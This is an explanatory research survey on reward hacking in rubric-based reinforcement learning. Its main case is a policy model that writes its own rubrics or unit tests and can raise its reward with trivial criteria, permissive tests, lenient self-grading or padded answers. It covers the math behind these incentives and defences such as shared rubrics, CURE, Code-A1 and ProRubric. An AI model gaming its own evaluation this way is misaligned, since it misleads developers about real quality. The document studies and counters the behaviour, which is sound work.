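# Reward hacking when a model writes its own evaluation criteria

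## Rubrics as training rewards, and who writes them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. A short script can score the answer to a maths problem with a known result, or a program that has tests to pass. No such script exists for medical advice or for a summary of a research field, so developers increasingly have a second model check each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. Some recent methods also let the model being trained write the rubric. That model can then raise its score by giving better answers, or by writing criteria that almost any answer would meet. Writing easy criteria is a form of reward hacking, and researchers have proposed several defences against it.

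### The training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic recipe. Researchers call the model under training the policy. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, known as rollouts (16 per prompt in this case, from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model). A second model, the grader, reads each rollout and decides for every criterion whether the rollout meets it; many papers call the grader a judge or a verifier. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the rollout's reward:

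$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The prompt is $x$, the rollout is $y$, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equals 1 if the grader judges that criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. A maths problem with a known answer is the special case with one criterion ($k=1$), which is a match with that answer.

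Suppose a user writes: "I've had my full daily dose of paracetamol and my head still hurts. Can I take a cold remedy too?" The policy replies: "Better not. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so you could go over the daily limit." Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Common mistakes get 0.9, and the wording of those criteria makes avoiding the mistake count as meeting them. An invented rubric with these weights might look like this:

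| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that cold remedies often contain paracetamol | 1.0 | yes |
| Tells the user to check the ingredients on the label | 0.7 | no |
| Suggests a pharmacist or doctor if the headache lasts | 0.3 | no |
| Avoids recommending more paracetamol | 0.9 | yes |

The reward is (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.66.

Whether 0.66 is good depends on the other rollouts. Most work in this area uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each rollout with its own group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

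$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three other answers to the paracetamol question scored 0.31, 0.90 and 1.00, the group mean would be 0.72. The advantages would come out at roughly −0.23 for the answer above and −1.53, 0.68 and 1.07 for the others. Training would therefore make the 0.66 answer slightly less likely, though it contained nothing wrong. And if all four answers had scored the same, whether 0.2 or 1.0, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

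Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, which did best in their tests, where the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, it beat training on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. A generic list applied to every prompt ("response is concise" and so on) did worse than rubrics tailored to the prompt, because it missed what each question required. The method therefore needs a separate rubric for every prompt, and training sets contain tens of thousands of prompts.

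### Reward hacking

A rubric score is a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, in which the true objective must get worse as the stand-in improves. The first definition also covers a policy whose score keeps rising after its answers stop improving.

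*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "well-organized", a criterion found in many rubrics. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary will satisfy it on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Training reinforces the habit at each step because the criterion never changes.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as grader. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model can be wrong too, but if it were merely harsher by a fixed amount, its score would not have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

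A gap like this can come from the grader or from the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two. They measured how often three stronger models all marked a criterion as unmet when the training grader had newly begun to mark it as met. With GPT-4o-mini as grader on medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or crediting a claim that the answer never made. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error, in which graders give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether.

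The more accurate grader did not fully close the gap. Strong models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong models judging without it preferred the answers of the model before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so adding more carried little penalty. The policy did not write the criteria in any of these experiments, so letting it do so adds a new problem to an existing one.

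### Four sources of rubrics

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, sort the methods by who writes the rubric.

Experts are the obvious choice to write rubrics. Physicians wrote the ones for HealthBench, and researchers often treat those as the reference for medical answers. Few projects can afford to have physicians write rubrics for a full training set.

The next option is to have a strong model write all the rubrics before training starts. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using reference answers. In their comparison, policies trained on physician-written rubrics scored 34.8% on held-out HealthBench prompts, about the same as the 35.9% for model-written rubrics. When the model writing the rubrics had no reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. These results suggest that a rubric writer's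 knowledge of a good answer matters more than whether the writer is human. However, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* that synthetic training data gave smaller gains than physician-written data, which they attribute to the quality of the synthetic set.

A rubric fixed in advance cannot adapt to what the policy does later. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a system that searches the web and writes long reports with citations, and it uses an outside model to revise the rubric during training. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from web search results, and this rubric stays in force throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares the policy's latest answers and proposes new criteria that reward strengths the rubric does not yet cover or penalise undesirable behaviour, such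 as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers. After each round, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

Without these updates, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on, so the updates gave a real but modest gain. In a second experiment, more relevant to who should write the rubrics, Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the open model from which DR Tulu started. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. So a rubric writer no stronger than the policy's starting point can still be useful. However, they used a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B and left using the model under training in its place as an option for future work.

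In later methods, the policy writes the rubric itself. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has one model write both its reasoning and the criteria for judging that reasoning. Guan and colleagues do much the same for open-ended questions. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write a rubric before its answer.

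### Why let the policy write its own

The first reason developers give for having a model write its own rubrics is cost, since they need no physicians and no paid access to another company's model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, add that outside supervision limits how far a model can improve, because people cannot judge abilities beyond their own. They train a single Qwen3-8B, alternating between 50 steps as an answerer and 50 as a rubric writer, while a much smaller frozen model grades the answers. The resulting policy averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics with the same small grader.

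That comparison makes self-writing look slightly better than it is. Rubrics from an ordinary Qwen3-8B, not trained to write rubrics, already gave 67.5%, so the training added less than two points. The argument about ceilings also has a weakness, because a policy that writes its own rubric from the prompt alone escapes the limits of an outside supervisor but is still limited by its own knowledge. It has no reference answer or search results to draw on. Rubric writers did worse without a reference answer in Gunjal and colleagues' test, and in a similar test by Shao and colleagues, rubrics written without search results scored lower than those written with them (55.6 against 56.7).

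Self-written criteria can also keep up with a changing policy. As the policy improves, its answers begin to meet the old criteria every time and show new faults that those criteria don't cover. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate work from EvoRubric, goes further and argues that rubrics need to change with the policy at every training step, and that updating them once per pass through the data is too slow.

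Having a model write its own criteria does not guarantee that the rewards will differ between answers, however. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated EvoLM's alternating scheme and counted how often every answer in a group received exactly the same reward. This happened on 27% to 32% of their test prompts up to step 800, and on 44% by step 1,000. The policy was then getting no signal from nearly half of those prompts, even though the same model was still being trained to write criteria that tell answers apart. The cause could be weak criteria or answers that had grown too alike, and Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule cannot distinguish the two.

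The last reason applies only when the policy can see the criteria. In the standard loop it can't, because the rubric goes only to the grader and the policy gets back only a number. Yu and colleagues put the rubric before the answer in the same output, so the model can see the requirements as it writes. The rubric then serves as a plan for the answer as well as a test of it.

### Writing the criteria is not grading against them

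Li and colleagues divide evaluation into two jobs, deciding what to check and checking it. The policy can do either job. In all the self-writing methods above, the policy decides what to check and a separate model does the grading.

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, train their policy, Qwen3-32B, on HealthBench prompts and have it grade its own answers against the physicians' rubrics. They did this mostly for speed. Each answer had about eleven criteria, and checking them with a separate grader took 70% to 80% of every training step. Self-grading cut the time per step by 35% early in training and 25% late, while using half as many processors.

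The obvious danger of self-grading is leniency. Before any training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers on the hardest part of HealthBench an average of 0.288, nearly double the 0.147 from GPT-4.1, the strongest grader. Kimi-K2, a larger open model, gave them 0.250. Training with self-grading still improved the policy. With GPT-4.1 grading the final results, the self-graded policy reached 0.500, compared with 0.446 for a policy trained with a frozen Qwen3-32B as grader, and its agreement with physicians' grading did not get worse during training. A grader that is uniformly too generous can still rank the answers in a group correctly, and GRPO uses only the ranking and the distances between rewards. These results come from one benchmark in one field, with physician-written rubrics in both training and testing, and the answers became longer and less clear.

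*MetaRubric* lists self-grading and the joint training of rubric writers as separate approaches, and their risks differ. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria when rubric and policy change together. Ye and colleagues' policy could misjudge whether an answer met a physician's criterion, but it could not replace that criterion with an easier one. A better grader can expose such a misjudgement, as GPT-4.1 did, but it does not protect against a criterion that almost any answer would meet, because even the most accurate grader would correctly mark that criterion as met.

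## Why easy criteria pay the model that writes them

Suppose a policy writes a rubric of $k$ equally weighted criteria and then answers the prompt. If the answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected score is the average of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

The formula holds even if the criteria overlap, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Better answers raise the average, but so does dropping a hard criterion or replacing it with an easy one.

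Take the paracetamol question from the previous section, with an invented rubric and invented probabilities:

| Criterion | Chance that the answer meets it |
|---|---|
| Addresses whether the user can take a cold remedy | 0.95 |
| Warns that cold remedies often contain paracetamol | 0.90 |
| Avoids recommending more paracetamol | 0.85 |
| Tells the user to check the ingredients on the label | 0.70 |
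| Suggests a pharmacist or doctor if the headache lasts | 0.60 |
| Explains what to do after taking too much | 0.50 |

The six criteria have an average chance of 0.75 of being met. If the policy drops the three hardest, the average rises to 0.90 with no change to the answer. To reach 0.90 with all six in place, the policy would have to get much better at the hard ones, for example by meeting each of them 90% of the time. It can score even higher by writing six trivial criteria that almost any answer to the prompt would meet, good or bad, such as "Replies in the user's language". If each has a 0.99 chance of being met, the expected score is 0.99.

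Removing criterion $i$ changes the average $\bar p$ by $(\bar p-p_i)/(k-1)$, so removing any criterion below the average raises it. The higher average can then leave other criteria below it. Here the average rises from 0.75 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the 0.85 criterion, which started above average, is now below it. The process stops only when just the easiest criterion is left.

A policy that sets the weights can raise its score without deleting any criteria. Tripling the weight of the three easiest criteria gives 0.825. Adding six trivial criteria to the original six also raises the score, to 0.87.

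### One rubric per answer, or one for the whole group

An expected score only matters if training acts on it. When the policy writes its rubric $\hat r$ and its answer $y$ in a single output, as in Think-with-Rubrics, one advantage $A$ applies to both parts:

$$A\log\pi(\hat r,y\mid x)=A\log\pi(\hat r\mid x)+A\log\pi(y\mid x,\hat r)$$

A positive advantage therefore makes the rubric more likely as well as the answer, whichever of them earned it.

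Four rollouts with equally good answers, each graded on its own six-criterion rubric, might meet three, four, five and six of their criteria, for scores of 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.0. GRPO would give them advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Because the answers are equally good, these differences come entirely from the rubrics, and training most strongly reinforces the rollout with the easiest one. This can happen without any planning by the policy, as long as some of the rubrics it samples are easier than others.

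Now grade all four answers on one shared rubric. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when rollout $i$ meets criterion $j$, and $\bar c_j$ is the share of the group that meets it, then

$$r_i-\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(c_{ij}-\bar c_j\right)$$

A criterion that every rollout meets contributes $1-1=0$ to each difference, so no rollout gains an edge from it.

Trivial criteria in a shared rubric still do some harm. If one of eight answers fails a trivial criterion by accident and the answers tie on everything else, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven 0.38, however small the gap in reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out that division because it treats a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much like one scoring 0, 0.5 and 1. Without the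 division, trivial criteria dilute the signal by shrinking every difference between answers.

Weng and colleagues have GPT-5 write one rubric per prompt before any answers exist, and all rollouts share it. A policy can also write shared rubrics, but sharing removes the incentive to write easy criteria only if the writer isn't rewarded for high scores. Suppose the policy samples four rubrics for a prompt, and each is rewarded with the average score it gives the answers. Rewards are then compared between rubrics, so the easiest rubric again gets the highest reward.

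### Three ways to reward the writer

The methods fall into three designs, which differ in how they reward the model that writes the criteria. This comparison is based on their reward formulas, since none of the papers discussed here tests all three designs against each other.

**The model that writes the criteria gets more reward when they are met.** This arrangement, used in the six-criterion example, directly rewards easy criteria. Yu and colleagues put half of the reward weight on the answer's score against its own rubric. They warn that the policy could write "a minimal set of trivial and easily satisfied criteria", which they try to prevent with a format reward. To measure how training changed the rubrics, they gave them to a Qwen3-8B judge as guidance on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that judge answers. Rubrics from the policy before reinforcement learning gave the judge 71.7%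 accuracy. After training with the self-written rubrics and no golden rubric (a rubric from outside the policy, treated as the correct one), accuracy fell to 68.1%, below the 71.3% from the original base model's rubrics. Training against golden rubrics alone raised it to 74.6%.

The answers improved even though the rubrics became worse guides to quality. Training on self-written rubrics raised the average on three instruction-following benchmarks from 53.2 to 57.2, slightly above the 56.8 from golden rubrics alone. Judging accuracy doesn't show whether the rubrics also became easier. Training was also short, with the best results at around 90 steps, so a slow drift towards trivial criteria would have had little time to show.

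**Some methods reward the writer for better criteria.** Sheng and colleagues reward criteria that predict correct answers, and Li and colleagues reward rubrics that rank pairs of answers correctly. *EvoRubrics* includes the standard deviation of a rubric's scores in its reward. A criterion that every answer meets earns nothing on these measures, so the writer no longer gains by making criteria easy. It can still exploit a poor measure of quality. For example, a criterion that counted commas would spread the scores without measuring how good the answers are. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion can separate answers while making an unsupported demand, and they also reward validity and agreement between rubrics.

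**The writer gets no reward but shares its weights with the answerer.** Training then never reinforces a rubric for being easy, but each update to the answerer also changes the writer, and nothing corrects the writer if its criteria drift or fail to keep up with better answers. Guan and colleagues tested this setup by removing only the writer's reward from their system, which still screened the criteria. Scores fell by 3.55 points on HealthBench and 3.82 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark.

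Sheng and colleagues ran a similar test that rewarded the writer only for correct formatting. The policy's score on the criteria climbed, but the correlation between meeting the criteria and reaching the right answer stayed flat. This suggests that the criteria had not improved, though the higher score could partly reflect better reasoning. With the full reward, the correlation rose and the criteria became harder to meet.

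Answers need a shared rubric even when the model isn't directly rewarded for writing it. A developer could keep the single-output format and exclude the rubric's text from the update, so that training never directly reinforces the rubric. But if each answer is still graded against its own rubric, training will reinforce some answers only because their rubrics were easy.

### What easy criteria look like

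Weng and colleagues warn GPT-5 against four kinds of low-value criteria. The first is criteria that saturate easily, such as "uses the target language" or "has no obvious grammar errors". A criterion is saturated when every current rollout meets it, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Trivial criteria are saturated from the start, but a demanding criterion can become saturated once the policy has learned to meet it. The opposite is a discriminative criterion, which some current rollouts meet and others don't.

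A criterion is gameable if a policy can meet it with keywords, templates, length or mechanical lists. "Mentions a pharmacist" would be an example for the paracetamol question. The policy can soon learn to add the word to every answer, although the criterion may look demanding at first if few answers include it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for spoiling good criteria in this way. The spoiled versions check for section headings, a minimum length, citation-like formatting, or a mention of a term whether or not the answer uses it correctly.

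Vague criteria, such as "overall high-quality response", make the grader rely on a general impression, so a lenient grader will usually mark them as met. Redundant criteria score the same thing more than once. Weng and colleagues give the example of "the answer is accurate" next to a criterion that already checks the dates, people and locations. Redundancy lets a writer count an easy criterion several times, though it doesn't make any single criterion easier. Adding three paraphrases of the 0.95 criterion to the paracetamol rubric would raise the expected score from 0.75 to about 0.82.

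Weng and colleagues ask for criteria that check how an answer uses an element instead of whether the element appears, and that still distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. They did not test how much these instructions improve the rubrics. Their set-up does not reward GPT-5 for writing easy criteria, whereas a policy that gets more reward when its criteria are met would be trained away from following these instructions.

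### Cheap criteria in a fixed rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the same probabilities $p_i$ to explain why easy criteria distort training even when the policy can't change the rubric. In a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ by a given amount adds reward in proportion to the criterion's weight, however hard the improvement was to make. With equal weights, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns as much as a reminder to drink water. A policy that maximises expected reward will therefore favour the reminder, which is very easy to add, over the decision, which takes clinical reasoning the policy can't reliably do.

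The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, with no proof that training will follow it. To check the incentive before any training, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They compared the usual sum with two versions of their remedy, which groups the criteria:

| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
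|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Deleting the most important advice lowers the summed score by less than a point, which is no more than a harmless paraphrase changes it. Naming one extra item more than makes up the loss.

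The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with summed criteria, using three random seeds. They scored the results on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the decline came early, and in a repeat of the runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

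The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this scoring, and it agreed with physicians' labels slightly less than the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). When two models compared the medical answers without a rubric, both chose the untrained model's answer more often, one in about two-thirds of the decided pairs and the other in 94%.

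### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The remedy, called ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{i\in g}q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

If the criteria are independent, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at a rate of

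$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h}\prod_{j\in g,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

The value of meeting a criterion now depends on how likely the answer is to meet the rest of its group. In the paracetamol rubric, one group could hold the criteria with probabilities 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and the other those with 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50. Under the plain sum, raising the probability of meeting any criterion increases the expected score at the same rate, 0.167. With the groups, the rate is 0.15 for the 0.95 criterion and 0.285 for the 0.50 criterion, so improving on the hard criterion is worth nearly twice as much as improving on the easy one.

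Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as ordering a needless test. ProRubric therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, stating what voids the whole group. One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

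The researchers trained the same model with several versions of the reward:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, with adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole checklist, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
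| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. The training examples don't seem to be the cause, since ordinary fine-tuning on answers that had scored well against such rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3.

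But one overall mark for the whole checklist did just as well as strict grouping, in line with Gunjal and colleagues' tests. Under both methods, no criterion earns credit on its own.

Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so extra material can still raise the total, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000. Part of the remaining drop may come from the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% the absence of a fault. Their evidence is correlational, but one result from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the idea. Adding a single criterion to the summed rubric, that the answer stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as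 much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric's groups gave 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria.

The effect also varies by field. Training on summed criteria lowered scores on a common set of appropriateness questions by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, where criteria typically ask for something like a derivation, naming an item received no credit, but adding correct material that nobody had asked for still raised the reward. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little of the loss in science. ProRubric did slightly worse than the plain sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where broad coverage is the aim.

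In all these experiments, the policy had to accept the rubric it was given. If it wrote the rubric and were rewarded for meeting it, grouping could strengthen the incentive to drop hard criteria. With the plain sum, deleting the 0.50 criterion from the paracetamol rubric raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.80. With the two groups above, deleting it raises the score from 0.41 to 0.55, because one hard criterion lowers the expected score of its whole group. A group of three trivial criteria, each with a 0.99 chance of being met, would still earn full credit 97% of the time.

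## The same failure with tests, specifications and tasks that a model sets itself

A test that a model writes for its own code can be too easy in the same way as a rubric criterion, even though a computer runs the test and no grader has to interpret it. Suppose a model has to write a function called `sort`, which puts a list of numbers in order, along with tests for it. One test might be `assert sort([]) == []`, which checks that sorting an empty list gives an empty list. Every correct program passes this test, but so does a program that always returns an empty list.

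The table shows how five invented programs, two correct and three faulty, would do on this test and three others:

| Test | Both correct programs | Always returns an empty list | Drops repeated numbers | Returns the list unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort([]) == []` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `sort([2,1]) == [1,2]` | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| `sort([3,1,3]) == [1,3,3]` | pass | fail | fail | fail |
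| `sort([3,1,3]) == [1,3]` | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The first three tests are correct, but only the third catches every faulty program. The fourth is wrong because it rejects the two correct programs and accepts a program that loses data.

### Rewarding tests that tell programs apart

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a method they call CURE to train a single model to write both programs and tests. They warn that rewarding a test based only on whether all the correct programs pass it encourages "trivial or overly permissive tests". In the table, the first three tests would get a reward of 1 and the last would get 0, so training would reinforce the empty-list test as strongly as the test that catches every fault.

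CURE has the model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and runs every program against every test. The result is a matrix of passes and fails like the one above. Each training problem also comes with ground-truth tests, which the model did not write, and CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all of them. In simplified notation, the reward for a generated test $u$ is

$$R_u=a_u\,n-f_u$$

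where $n$ is the number of faulty programs, $f_u$ is the number of faulty programs that pass the test, and $a_u$ is 1 if every correct program passes and 0 otherwise. The four tests in the table would earn 0, 2, 3 and −1. After GRPO's comparison within the group, their advantages would be about −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 and −1.26, so training would make the empty-list test less likely.

The formula comes from an analysis of how well tests pick the right program out of several candidates, when the winner is the program that passes the most tests. The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a faulty program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. On an average test, a correct program leads a faulty one by

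$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is the chance that only the correct program passes, and the second is the chance that only the faulty one does. If $\mu$ is positive, the correct program passes more of the $m$ tests than the faulty one with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\mu^2m/8}$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows. If $\mu$ is negative, adding tests makes the choice worse. If a model wrote only tests like the empty-list one, $p_{01}$ would be 1 and $\mu$ could not be positive, however accurate the tests were. CURE's reward for each test is an estimate of $\mu$.

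Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B for 100 steps with the simpler reward. Faulty programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward. The simpler reward produced more permissive tests, as they had warned, but the difference was moderate and the tests were far from trivial.

After 350 steps of training with the full reward, the share of tests that the 7B and 14B models wrote correctly rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks. The share of problems they solved rose by 5.3 points on the first attempt, and by 9.0 points when they wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most of their own tests.

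CURE avoids the incentive described in the previous section because it rewards a program only for passing ground-truth tests, so the model cannot raise the program's score by writing easy tests. The method needs no reference programs, but it does need problems that come with trustworthy tests (here, about 4,500 problems). In a further experiment, a 4B model trained with CURE wrote the tests used to reward a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. However, the test writer had already finished its own training, and Wang and colleagues leave joint training without labelled data to future work.

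### Two models with opposed rewards

The model in CURE writes its tests from the problem description alone, so it cannot aim them at a mistake in a particular program. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) want the test writer to read the program first, but they argue that this is unsafe when the same model writes both the program and the tests. The model could write trivial tests for its own code, and the reward for passing them would make up for the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion.

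Their solution is to train two models with opposed rewards. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, in sizes from 1.5B to 7B. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass tests, and the test model gets a higher reward when they fail. For each question, the code model writes eight programs. The test model reads each program and writes eight test suites for it, each with a fixed number of tests.

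Opposed rewards could lead the test model to write tests with wrong answers, which would make every program fail. Code-A1 therefore runs each test's input through a reference solution supplied with the question. It discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier test. If a test's expected output is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference solution's output, but the test model loses credit for the error.

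The last part is a store of past failures, called the Mistake Book. It holds the tests that earlier programs failed on each question, and it drops a test once new programs have passed it often enough. If $P_{\text{hist}}$ is the share of stored tests that a program passes and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the share of new ones, averaged over the suites written for it, the code model's reward is

$$R_C=\tfrac12\left(P_{\text{hist}}+P_{\text{new}}\right)$$

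The test model's reward for a suite combines the share of valid tests, $V$, with a measure of difficulty. Here $P_{\text{new}}$ is the pass rate on that suite alone:

$$R_T=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12\left(P_{\text{hist}}-P_{\text{new}}+1\right)$$

When the store holds nothing for a question, the code model's reward is just $P_{\text{new}}$, and the difficulty term becomes $1-P_{\text{new}}$. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5.

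These formulas still give some reward for easy tests. Suppose a program passes 80% of the stored tests. A demanding suite, with 80% of its tests valid and a pass rate of 60%, earns $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.6=0.70$. A trivial suite, with every test valid and a pass rate of 100%, also earns $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.70$. The test model gains from writing harder tests only if it can still predict most of the answers.

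### What the separation achieved

The researchers compared Code-A1 with two other ways of training the code model. One used the dataset's own tests, which the paper calls human-annotated, although the dataset is a synthetic one. The other had a single model write both programs and tests, without showing it the programs when it wrote the tests. The scores are averages over three coding benchmarks:

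| Model size | Untrained | Dataset's own tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led the single model by at most 1.5 points, and by only 0.3 at 7B. Its tests were also only slightly better overall. The paper scores tests by multiplying their accuracy by the share of deliberately broken programs they catch, and at 7B Code-A1 scored 19.74 against the single model's 19.52. Code-A1's tests were more accurate, but with five samples the single model's tests caught more of the broken programs at all three sizes (55.57% against 53.14% at 7B), even though Code-A1 rewards tests for catching faults.

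*Code-A1* also reports that its 7B model beat CURE's 14B model by 70.72 to 68.05, and acknowledges that the two started from different base models. This difference matters because the 7B model scored 68.35 before any training, already above CURE's 14B model.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5B model:

| Version | Coding score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
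| Full method | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Test model cannot see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Test model does not predict the answers | 56.59 | 2.43 |

Seeing the program mattered most for coding. Without it, the two-model method scored 55.00, slightly below the 55.88 of the single model, which also could not see the programs. So separating the models did not improve the code by itself. Its value depends on whether showing the program would be unsafe without it. The store of past failures mainly helped the code model, which otherwise reintroduced bugs it had already fixed.

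Seeing the code model's program can help the test model find faults that the dataset's tests miss. In one example, the task was to find all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program passed the dataset's tests but listed the same set more than once when numbers repeated. After training, the test model produced inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose this fault.

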